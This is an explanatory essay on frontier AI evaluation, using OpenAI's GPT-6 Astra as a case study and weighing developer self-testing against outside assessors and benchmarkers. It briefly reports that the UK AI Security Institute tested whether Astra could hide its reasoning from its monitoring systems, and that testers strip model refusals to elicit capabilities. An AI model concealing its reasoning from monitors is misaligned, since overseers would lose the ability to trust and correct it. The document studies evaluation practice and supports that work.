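# Who should evaluate frontier AI models, and whether developers' published benchmark results are enough for release decisions

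## How a frontier model is tested before release, and who does the testing

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of ability reached so far. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google test each one before they offer it to the public, and they publish results in two places. The launch post, written for customers, includes a benchmark grid, which is a table with one score for each model on each test. The system card is a much longer report on the model's risks and the tests the developer used to look for them. The developer runs most of these tests itself, and it normally also decides whether to release the model and with which safeguards.

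Outside organisations also test models, some before launch and many more after it. People in the field disagree about how much of the testing these organisations should do, and about whether a developer's own results are enough to base a release decision on. Much of that disagreement is about how scores are produced.

### How a score comes about

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. In an invented coding example, a small program sorts a shop's orders by date but puts every order from 29 February in the wrong place. The model receives the program with a request to fix it and returns a changed version. A script then runs twelve checks that the model never saw. If all twelve pass, the model has solved the task. A model that solves 60 out of 100 such tasks scores 60%.

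Code is easy to mark because testers can run it. An open question, such as why a laboratory experiment failed, needs a written marking guide, and another AI model often does the marking. The UK AI Security Institute, a government tester, says in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that it calibrates these automatic graders against marks from human experts. Marking can also go wrong in coding tests. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the public grader for SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding security flaws, could not accurately trace a flaw to its cause, so OpenAI added an AI agent to do that part of the marking.

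The model in the date example can only produce text. The harness, the software around the model during a test, supplies everything else: the instructions, the tools, the memory, the retries and the loop that controls when to stop. A model that fails in a basic harness, where it reads the program once and writes a repair without running it, may pass in one that lets it run the program, see which orders end up in the wrong place, and try again.

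Small choices in the test harness matter when scores are close. In a footnote to *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's launch post, OpenAI explains that on the coding benchmark FrontierCode it gave Astra an extra instruction to create no needless test files, reuse existing code and follow the project's conventions. OpenAI says that its coding product uses a similar instruction and that it did not optimise the wording for the test, which is a fair defence. But Astra scored 53.3% on the main set, against 53.5% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 53.4% for its Claude Opus 5, and with gaps that small, readers can't tell from the results table what the instruction contributed.

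A test also limits how much computing a model may use while working on each task. This computing is called inference compute, and the limit is the compute budget. Testers measure inference compute in tokens, money or time. Tokens are the pieces of text, each roughly the size of a short word, that models read and write. Business customers pay by the token, and Astra costs $50 per million tokens of output. A model that reasons at length before it answers uses tokens for that reasoning. In the date example, a model with a small budget may run out before it finds the fault, while a model with a hundred times as much can test several repairs and keep the one that works.

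Testers can limit the tokens a model uses, the time it has, or the number of separate attempts it gets at each task. On ExploitGym, which asks a model to turn known software flaws into working attacks, OpenAI capped the tokens but set no time limit. On PostTrainBench Lite, where the model has to improve a smaller AI model, OpenAI allowed five hours instead of the full version's ten. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt, which is the figure in the grid, and 99.2% within four.

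Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's best performance. Testers rewrite prompts, add tools, train the model further on similar tasks, or get around the safeguards that make it refuse. The AI Security Institute uses all of these methods, but conceded in its early account that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to match the most a well-motivated attacker could get from a model. Tuning the harness on the test tasks will inflate the score, so the institute uses separate tasks for tuning and testing.

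### From training to launch: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It is a useful example because its test results were bad enough to change what OpenAI did.

Developers use these tests to apply their safety frameworks, which are published policies on which capabilities call for which safeguards. A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous ability at which the policy requires more safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold in an area until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. At "Critical", it must also have safeguards in place during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. Other developers have similar policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the outside evaluator METR, found that their shared features include an intention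 to test in ways that do not underestimate a model's capabilities, and specified times for testing before, during and after deployment.

Testing starts well before launch. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* separates research, internal deployment and external deployment. For internal deployment, Astra had to pass alignment evaluations before staff could use it widely as a coding agent. These evaluations examine whether a model keeps to what people have authorised it to do. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the launch, that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened protections.

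For biological and chemical weapons, comparing a model with the threshold appears to need almost no judgment. The High threshold concerns whether a model could meaningfully help novices create known threats. OpenAI ran four tests of laboratory troubleshooting and set an "indicative threshold" for each, based on human experts' results. Because it trains its models to refuse some of these questions, it also calculated a second score that counts every refusal as a success.

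| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra | Astra, refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

Astra passed three of the four, one of them only on the adjusted count, and OpenAI treats it as High as a precaution. On four further tests, meant to catch the Critical level of helping experts design new pathogens, Astra stayed below every threshold. How reassuring that is depends on where the thresholds were set. For three of those tests, OpenAI writes that setting a threshold "is difficult", and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. Anthropic had similar difficulty with its model Mythos 5. It judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for help with novel chemical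 and biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

Cybersecurity required even more judgment because no benchmark directly measures either of the abilities that would make a model Critical. The first is finding previously unknown flaws and building working attacks on them "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". The second is devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of them in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw but broke in using a different one it recalled. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 flaws made public more recently. Astra scored 39.0% on it, and its predecessor,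 GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 5.5%.

Staff experts then had Astra attack a real browser and a real operating system, supervising for safety and giving no hints. After 29 hours, it had a working attack on a version of the browser that turned out to lack some protections, and 12 hours later it had one on the official release. It took less than 12 hours to develop a working attack on the operating system. OpenAI concluded from all this evidence that Astra was its first model to reach Critical.

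Outside organizations also tested Astra before launch. The security firm Irregular found that it solved 86 of 226 challenges in attacking real software and hardware, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. A developer could have argued for the lower level on that result alone, but the alarming evidence came from inside the company. SecureBio, a nonprofit, tested biological skills on a version of the model with refusals removed. The UK AI Security Institute examined whether Astra could hide its reasoning from its monitoring systems, but had too little time to finish the part on longer, independent work.

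OpenAI describes its capability tests as "a lower bound on potential capabilities", since more prompting, longer runs or a different harness might bring out more. The evidence went with that caveat to the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders that recommends safeguards. Company leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Outside testers supply evidence but have no vote. Leadership found the safeguards sufficient, and OpenAI released Astra with its most advanced cybersecurity abilities withheld from ordinary users.

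The system card and the launch post appeared together. On 22 September, OpenAI revised the card's results for Astra on a set of health tests after finding that it had configured them wrongly. The launch post has a table with 40 rows and six columns, four of them for competitors' models, and many cells are blank. OpenAI notes under the table that each score is the best result from any of the reasoning levels a user can choose. Two of the rows are indexes compiled by an outside firm, Artificial Analysis. Astra ranks third of the five models scored on the firm's coding index. The post introduces Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", but it ranks fourth of the six models scored on the firm's general Intelligence Index, with 61.2 points, behind three Claude models.

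### What a score is for

People read these numbers for three purposes, and a grid that serves one of them can fail another.

A buyer wants to know how well the product on sale will do the buyer's own work, and at what price. A model's highest published score may come from an effort setting that costs more than the buyer would pay. In cybersecurity, the product can also perform very differently from the model as tested. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench with OpenAI's production safeguards switched off. In a separate OpenAI test of writing demonstration attacks, a routine job for people who defend networks, it completed 2.4% of the tasks with the standard safeguards on and 92% under the company's access scheme for vetted defenders. A security firm that bought ordinary access because of the published scores would have got a product that could do little of this work.

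Someone tracking progress cares less about any one product than about whether this year's scores are comparable with last year's. The tasks, harness, budget and scoring method must stay the same, and often they do not. OpenAI changed its scoring of ExploitBench slightly between the GPT-5.6 Sol card and the Astra card to match the public leaderboard, and results rose a little. The test must also be hard enough to measure further improvement. ExploitBench cannot do this at a score of 100%, and OpenAI has already retired two older cybersecurity tests for that reason.

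A release decision depends on what a determined person could do with the model's help, what the model might do unasked, and whether the safeguards would stop either. Most of the scores in the benchmark grid have little bearing on this. Astra's 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, interests people who track progress and may interest buyers, but it does not show whether a novice could use the model to grow a pathogen. A low score offers little reassurance unless the testers tried about as hard as an attacker would. Testing seldom produces a plain yes or no on release. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey of current practice, describes tests before deployment as also informing the conditions of release and the design of safeguards. The AI Security Institute thought the science too young for even an independent test to certify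 that a model is safe.

### The four kinds of tester

The developer has the most access to the model and to test material, but it also has a commercial interest in releasing the model. It has versions without safeguards, and it can build tests from private material, as OpenAI did with 41 real bugs from its own research experiments.

Independent benchmarkers, such as Artificial Analysis, run the same tests on many developers' models and publish comparable scores, usually with no more access than any customer has. Customer access can limit testing. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* recounts that when evaluators tested Claude Fable 5, the model refused some prompts, and others went to a weaker model.

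A third-party assessor examines a model or a developer with access that the public lacks. METR, for example, published an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in partnership with Anthropic in September 2026. According to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for such work but accepts free access and tokens. Some assessors are starting to work inside developers as embedded evaluators, with access to staff, systems and records that is meant to be close to that of senior employees. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR and three other organisations for a pilot in November 2026. Within two days, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quoted critics who found the access much narrower than the company had promised. Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier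 AI development?* in September 2026 that assessors also have no agreed standard for what a rigorous audit involves.

Government institutes can draw on national security knowledge that private testers do not have. Besides its work on Astra, the UK AI Security Institute, the main example here, tested Claude Opus 5 on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Anthropic reported the results alongside its own five cybersecurity tests.

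Astra's developer chose the tests, set most of the thresholds, ran the most important experiments and made the release decision. It reached a more severe verdict than the results from one of its outside testers required. Should the public rely on that happening again, or how much of the evaluation behind a release has to come from outside the developer? And if a score depends on the harness, the elicitation and the compute budget, whoever runs the test, what does a fair comparison between two models require?

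## The case for developers testing their own models

OpenAI's own tests put GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level, though the company could have argued for a lower level from an outside firm's results alone. People who want developers to remain the main testers of their models can fairly cite this as an example of that arrangement working.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, writes in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that outside assessments "can complement – but do not replace" a company's internal safety processes. It describes their use "where appropriate".

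### What the developer has that others lack

As a model changes during training, the developer saves copies of it, called checkpoints, which outsiders rarely see. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes how companies can look for early warning signs during training, pick out the runs that need closer testing, and adjust when they test if a new model is much larger or its release would be hard to reverse. An assessor who receives the model only when it is nearly finished cannot do these things.

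The developer can also start with cheap tests and move to expensive ones if the results warrant them. If a new model scores consistently below an older one that was safe enough to release, that comparison may be enough. If it doesn't, the developer can test whether the model supplies a particular skill, such as laboratory technique, whose lack experts think holds attackers back. If it does, the next step is a test that takes more people, money and time. Novices work through a simulation of the attack's main stages, some with the model and some without, and the developer compares how often each group succeeds.

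Another argument for in-house testing is the need for secrecy. Some test questions would help an attacker, and anyone who stole the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would have a copy of it. The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to receive "only the minimum information necessary", and warns that it may be impossible to repeat a test exactly where doing so would reveal trade secrets. It also says that few outside organisations can do this work rigorously and securely.

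Daniel Lyons of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (2026) that developers have "reputational and commercial incentives to self-police when the stakes are high", and that lawsuits will reinforce them. His example is Anthropic's handling of its Mythos model, which no government had ordered. In April 2026 the company held the model back from the public after internal tests showed that it could find and exploit security flaws across the digital economy. Anthropic then gave a small group of companies access so that they could improve their defences.

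Lyons argues against government approval of new models. He writes that a drug's chemistry is fixed, but a language model can meet a nearly infinite range of inputs. If developers with full access can't predict a model's failures, he argues, a government certificate offers false security. But the same reasoning weakens a developer's own assurance that its model is safe. Lawsuits also come after the harm, which is a serious drawback if the harm is a pandemic.

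### What outsiders would still do

The Frontier Model Forum says outside assessors can confirm a developer's work by rerunning tests or by checking its methods and reasoning. For instance, if a developer reports that a model falls just below the threshold for autonomous AI research, an assessor might rerun only the tests behind that finding. Assessors can also try their own methods, including attacks on the safeguards, and supply expertise the company lacks.

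The Forum acknowledges that such reruns turn up mistakes in the original testing, scores that shift with small changes to a prompt, and biased scoring methods. These findings are a problem for its view that reruns are optional. In its account, developers engage assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", so the company decides who does the assessment, when, and what they examine. A developer that did not want a second opinion on a borderline result could choose not to ask for one.

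Trade associations have fought to keep outside audits optional. In 2026 Illinois legislators passed SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2028. In *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, written for the trade association NetChoice, Bos (2026) asked the governor to veto the bill. She wrote that companies would face penalties of up to $3 million unless they found auditors who do not yet exist to apply standards that nobody has written, and that money spent on compliance would not go to safety research. Another trade association, CCIA, warned of "process for process's sake" in *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026) and urged Illinois to study feasibility first, as Virginia is doing. The head of a third, Chamber of Progress, told WIRED that the bill would "force companies to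 expose sensitive systems" (*Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*). The Developers Alliance had earlier told the US government that "risk should be self-assessed", in a comment cited in NTIA's *Required Evaluations*.

The governor signed the bill in July. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) argues that the 2028 date leaves time to develop standards, and that auditors need only check whether a company followed its own published safety framework. Bos also warned of harm to startups, but the audit duty applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The lack of standards is a better objection, but developers' own tests have no agreed standard either. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the bill, so the trade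 groups are defending self-testing more firmly on this point than two of the leading developers.

### The conflict of interest

A company that tests its own product also wants to sell it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits with deep access to private information, says it is right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", given the record of self-checking in other industries. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed reporting standard, cites Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars, and the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market.

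Both companies set out to deceive, but a conflict of interest can distort results without anyone lying. Developers with a launch date decide how long to work on the prompts, how many attempts to count and whether to spend another week on a borderline result. Each choice may be defensible, but all of them may still bias the results in the same direction.

Lyons replies that developers also have a reputation to protect, which gives them a reason to report bad results. Companies do sometimes publish alarming results about their own models, as they did with Mythos and Astra. But the public mostly learns of dangerous results from the developers themselves. A result that a company played down, or never looked for, would be hard to detect unless someone else had access, as METR did when it found that an Anthropic risk report had understated how far AI was speeding up the company's research.

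Companies can also separate the people who test models from the people who build them, as the Frontier Model Forum recommends. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) goes further and proposes a standing team that would audit models, systems and governance, staffed by employees, outside contractors or both. Separation should make testers more objective, but it doesn't change who makes the release decision. At OpenAI, for example, leadership may reject what the company's internal safety advisers recommend.

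Outside auditors have conflicts of interest too. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that auditors whom developers choose and pay have a financial reason to be lenient. It proposes mandatory liability insurance, so that insurers lose money if they misjudge the risk. This is a good argument against letting developers pick their auditors, but it doesn't reduce the conflict of interest in self-testing.

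### Publishing enough for others to check

A more moderate position is that developers should do the testing but publish enough for outsiders to judge it. STREAM is an attempt to define what is enough for chemical and biological benchmarks. McCaslin and colleagues drew up its 28 criteria, in six groups, with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies.

| Group | What the developer should report |
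|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | The danger in question, the scores that would rule it in or out, and a sample question with an answer |
| Construction and marking | The number and type of questions, the origin of the answer key, and how reliable the markers were, whether human or AI |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards switched on, and the methods used to draw out its ability |
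| Performance | Average or best scores, the uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | Human scores and how the testers obtained them, or another point of comparison |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, the evidence that would have overturned it, any notable disagreements, and the time allowed for interpreting results before release |

Each criterion has a minimum version and a stricter one for full credit. On thresholds, the developer must at least say whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the ability. For full credit, the developer must give the score ranges and say whether it set them before or after the test. In the standard's invented example, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, would be strong evidence against expert-level skill in laboratory troubleshooting.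 A higher score would call for more testing.

Under STREAM, developers may leave out dangerous or commercially sensitive details if they show them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and that body vouches for them in the report. This answers much of the secrecy argument. But STREAM grades only the reporting, so a bad test can get full marks if it is completely documented, and full marks don't guarantee that a rerun would produce similar scores.

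*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to the system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The cards came out in spring 2025, before the standard existed. For most tests, two of the three researchers graded the reporting separately, then all three researchers settled the disagreements and sent their judgments to the companies for comment.

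Some criteria are alternatives, so no more than 23 apply to any one test. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria on one of its biology tests and 8 of 22 on another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. A card combining the best practice from all three companies would have at least partly met 16 criteria, eight of them fully. None of the companies met the other seven, which included giving a sample question, describing elicitation in full and stating what evidence would have changed the conclusion.

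Some of the omissions changed what a reader would conclude. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model was ahead on three of six tests and roughly level on the others, although the experts had taken a harder version of one of the six. On a virology test, OpenAI reported 59% for both o3 and its predecessor o1, which looks like no progress, but it had used a format with a single correct choice. SecureBio, which designed the test, recommends a harder format in which the model must find every correct answer. When SecureBio later ran that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Anthropic reported results on 33 private questions about biological weapons without showing any of them, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions tested recall or planning.

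Three cards from one season are a small sample, and the three researchers graded them against a standard they had helped write. They also picked some of the most detailed cards of the time, so other companies' reporting was probably worse.

### From the score to the conclusion

Even a well-documented test may not support the developer's conclusion. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, argued that this was the norm. For tests to show that a model is safe, the testers must have drawn out roughly what the model can do, and the resulting score must be low enough to rule out the danger. In his view, the companies had mostly established neither.

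His biology example is o3. OpenAI reported four tests of knowledge and troubleshooting. o3 did so well on the first that OpenAI described the test as "reaching saturation", and it matched or beat human experts on the rest. Yet OpenAI concluded that its models were only "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats. It didn't explain how it reached that conclusion from the scores, or which scores would have led to a different one. The conclusion may have been right, since a model can answer questions about laboratory work better than an expert and still be a poor guide for a beginner, but readers of the system card couldn't tell whether it was.

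On elicitation, Stein-Perlman offered examples that he admitted were cherry-picked:

- Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6 on some AI research tasks where METR had got 0.51, though Anthropic said that the scores were not directly comparable.
- Google DeepMind's score on its only test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when it recalculated to allow several attempts.
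- Other researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better elicitation, and on one set the score went from 5% to 100%.

He added that Meta's model turned out not to have dangerous cyber abilities, so the company's conclusion was correct even though the test couldn't support it.

Replies to Stein-Perlman's post on the forum LessWrong were divided. A commenter called sanxiyn agreed with him about cybersecurity, saying that Claude Sonnet 4 could already find previously unknown flaws, but gave no details. Another, Noosphere89, defended the very high thresholds that Stein-Perlman had called absurd, arguing that the tests needed little long-term memory and no continuous learning, so a high score was weak evidence of real usefulness. This defense implies that the tests are nearly worthless, and Noosphere89 still faulted Anthropic for not explaining its reasoning. Astra's attack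 on a real browser, after 41 hours of work, has also made the argument much weaker than it was in 2025, when it was reasonable. Stein-Perlman asked "So what?" under his own post, because he doubted that test results affected companies' decisions much.

Astra is a counterexample to that doubt, since its results led OpenAI to delay the model and restrict access to its strongest cyber abilities. Reporting has also improved in places. In October 2025, Reed and colleagues noted that OpenAI used "indicative thresholds" internally and suggested that it share them. The Astra card lists them for its biology tests, so readers can see which ones the model passed.

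Developers have also begun to rest their case for release on safeguards. One of the posts linked from *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, dated August 2025, is titled "AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing". OpenAI made this kind of case for releasing Astra. A developer that accepts the worse reading of its capability tests no longer has to show that the scores are low enough, but it does have to show that its safeguards will hold, and it can't do that with a capability score.

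### What developers leave out altogether

Developers report little on other subjects. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh et al., 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published at release and 183 later sources, 152 of them entirely by outsiders. It covered seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial cost, and the labour of data labellers and content moderators. A report scored 0 on a subject if it had nothing about it, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for results with little on method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the evaluation. Developers' reports averaged 0.72, and outside evaluations averaged 2.62.

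The method accounts for part of that gap. A release report scored 0 on any subject it skipped, whereas the researchers found the outside papers by searching for those subjects. The scores also measure how much detail a source gives, and a detailed evaluation can still be poor.

Changes within single companies are better evidence. Meta published detailed bias results for its OPT model and its first two Llama models, but only a vague mention for Llama 4. Environmental reporting across the industry fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023, although Meta kept it up. Companies had shown they could report these things, so difficulty alone doesn't explain why they stopped. The researchers interviewed a small number of developers' staff about the reasons. On the environment, one said that "companies don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything". Another said that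 companies often run such evaluations only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

Labour was the least covered category. Only about 12% of developers' reports covered it, and outsiders had published almost nothing on it either. Outsiders with access to a model can test it for bias, but they need the developer to tell them how many people labelled its training data and in which countries.

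## The case for independent benchmarkers rerunning the tests

Readers may be unable to compare two developers' scores, even when both developers report them honestly, because each company chooses its own prompts, harness and compute budget. One remedy is for an outside organisation to run every model under a single published method. The venture capital firm 8VC, which has a stake in Vals AI, one of the companies doing this work, compares it in *Announcing Our Investment in Vals* to the work of UL, a laboratory that tests electrical equipment.

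In 2023, Micah Hill-Smith was building a legal research assistant and found almost nobody independently measuring the quality, speed and cost of AI models. He and George Cameron then founded Artificial Analysis, whose indexes appear in OpenAI's launch post for Astra. In Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026), a podcast interview, Hill-Smith said they couldn't rely on developers' figures because the companies "would all prompt the models differently". He cited Google, which put 32 worked examples for each topic into Gemini 1.0 Ultra's prompt to beat GPT-4's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test.

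### How Artificial Analysis builds its index

The firm's Intelligence Index combines nine tests into one score. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced the current, fifth version on 27 October. The details below come from its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

| Test | What the model does | Tasks | Runs | Weight | Private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Long business projects that end in spreadsheets, slides or memos | 91 | 1 | 15% | Yes |
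| AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across simulated business software | 657 | 1 | 5% | Yes |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 100 | 5 | 5% | No |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to real open-source software | 132 | 3 | 15% | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Technical work through a command line | 66 | 3 | 10% | No |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research through a command line | 70 | 3 | 15% | No |
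| CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics | 40 | 5 | 10% | Yes |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual questions, scored partly on how often the model makes up an answer | 3,000 | 1 | 15% | Yes |
| HLE-Diamond | Expert-level academic questions | 1,000 | 1 | 10% | No |

The marking depends on the task. Scripts check the Terminal-Bench results. FrontierCode combines scripts with an AI judge, and a change that fails any essential check scores zero. AutomationBench gives no credit to a model that finishes the job but breaks a rule on the way. An AI judge might favour models from its own developer, so when the firm used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to mark a test of office work, it checked for this bias and found none, according to Latent Space.

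Models can answer the same question differently each time. Hill-Smith said the firm runs a new test many times to find out how many repeats it needs, and aims to keep the whole index accurate to within one point either way, at 95% confidence. On version 5, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, GPT-6 Astra 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol 55. If that margin applies to version 5, Opus 5.5's one-point lead over Astra may be due to chance.

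On many tests that involve tools, every model works in the same harness, a free program called Stirrup. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) describes one of these tests, a set of 161 questions about scientific images that each model attempted three times. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 64% and answered 103 questions correctly on all three runs. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 60% and 59%, but Sonnet made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task. Cost per task varied almost a hundredfold between models. For its main index, Artificial Analysis calculates cost from the tokens a model used and their price.

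The index changes often. The changelog in Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* dates versions 4.2 and 4.3 to 4 and 7 September 2026, days after Astra's launch. Astra scored 61.2 in OpenAI's launch post and 57 on version 5, but the tests changed in between, so the drop doesn't mean the model got worse. Artificial Analysis now has a separate Progress Index for people tracking progress, meant to keep one scale over time.

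### Vals AI and private test sets

Public test questions can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then recall an answer it couldn't have worked out. Vals AI, which tests models on professional work in fields such as finance and healthcare, has three sets of questions for most of its benchmarks. A public set shows readers what the questions are like. Companies can license a larger private set for their own testing. Vals AI bases its published scores only on a third set, which it never releases. Its lead investor, the venture capital firm a16z, says in *Investing in Vals* that the company limits the number of runs on its private sets.

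The protection is incomplete. Vals AI says it can show statistically that results on the licensed set correlate with results on the secret one. That helps a company check its own product, but a developer could also tune a model on the licensed questions and expect its published score to rise. When a model is tested on its developer's servers, the developer also receives the questions, though not the answers.

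Vals AI publishes cost and response time beside each score. In October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon led its main index with 68.90% at $15.68 per test, according to Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks*. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.97% at $32.14 per test, about twice the cost.

Vals AI also publishes error bars. For a test that it runs once, it divides the standard deviation of the scores on individual questions by the square root of the number of questions. A model that solves 60 of 100 tasks has a standard error of about 4.9 percentage points, so a rival that solves 63 hasn't clearly beaten it. This calculation leaves out the effect of a different prompt or a second run. For two benchmarks that it runs several times, the company measures how much the average varies between runs, which leaves out luck in the choice of questions. The two kinds of error bar look the same on a chart but measure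 different kinds of uncertainty.

### Epoch AI's common scale

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, works on a different problem: models released years apart have often taken different tests. Its Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, borrows a method from school examinations. If two pupils sat different exams but enough other pupils sat both, an examiner can work out which exam was harder and adjust for it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

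expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Epoch AI estimates each model's capability, and each test's difficulty and slope, by finding the values that best fit all the scores it has. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. The slope measures how sharply the test separates models around that level. For example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model that improved from 140 to 150 on the ECI would go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so an ECI value is meaningful only relative to other models' values.

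The ECI combines scores from different harnesses on one scale. Of the 59 tests in Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, Epoch AI runs 13 itself, takes scores for 32 from outside leaderboards, and takes scores for 14 from developers' reports. Epoch AI accepts that developers may pick flattering results, but says that it and the outside leaderboards publish good and bad results alike. The 14 developer-reported tests are also mostly older ones, such as MMLU, and should have little effect on the ranking of current models. When a model has scores from several effort settings, the index uses the highest, as OpenAI did in Astra's launch grid.

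Epoch AI publishes its code for the tests it runs itself and, for some of them, complete logs of the models' answers. It runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, a science test.

### What a launch grid lacks

A developer chooses which tests to include in its own benchmark table. A benchmarker that runs a fixed set of tests on every model can't drop a test because one model did badly on it.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski, of Epoch AI, and Bloom, a mathematician, make a similar argument about mathematics. AI companies have announced solutions to famous open problems, but often without disclosing how many other problems the model failed to solve, what the attempts cost or how much mathematicians helped. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore gave five models the same 68 unsolved problems, mostly posed by Paul Erdős, in one public harness. Each model had up to $300 and 72 hours per problem,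 and a proof-checking program marked the results. Astra scored 3% and the other four scored zero.

A benchmarker still chooses what to test, and that choice can decide the ranking. Gemini 4 Argon came first of 41 models on Vals AI's index. Later that month it came sixth on Artificial Analysis's index, with 50 points, well behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which it had beaten on Vals AI's. Both results may be right, since the indexes contain different tasks, so a buyer has to check which tasks resemble the work it needs done.

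Scoring every model by the same rule doesn't always make a test fair. Yi-34B-Chat scored 15% in Epoch AI's runs of GPQA Diamond, below the 25% expected from random guessing, because it put its answers in the wrong format.

### Who pays the benchmarkers

8VC also compares Vals AI to a credit rating agency, a less flattering comparison than the one with UL. Bond issuers pay the agencies that rate their bonds, and before the 2008 financial crisis those agencies gave top ratings to mortgage securities that later failed. Benchmarkers have some of the same conflicts of interest.

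Artificial Analysis sells reports to businesses and private benchmarking to AI companies, but Hill-Smith said that "no one pays to be on the website". When a developer gives the firm private access to a model, that version could be better than the one customers get, so he said the firm repeats the tests through accounts that the developer can't recognise. He said developers accept this because each wants to be sure that its competitors can't cheat. These precautions are sensible, but the interview isn't independent confirmation that they work, because Artificial Analysis lists the interviewer, Shawn Wang, among its backers.

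The firm has other ties to the industry. In September, it launched a cybersecurity index with IBM, NVIDIA, Vercel and Collinear AI as partners, using some tests that partners contributed (Artificial Analysis, 2026). IBM and NVIDIA also make AI models, and Vercel's founder, Guillermo Rauch, backs Artificial Analysis. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, built FrontierCode, which carries 15% of the weight in the firm's main index.

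Vals AI raised $40 million in August 2026 at a valuation of $400 million. In *Series A*, Krishnan (2026) wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI had cited its results, and that its revenue was eight times its 2025 total. He didn't say how much of that revenue came from developers.

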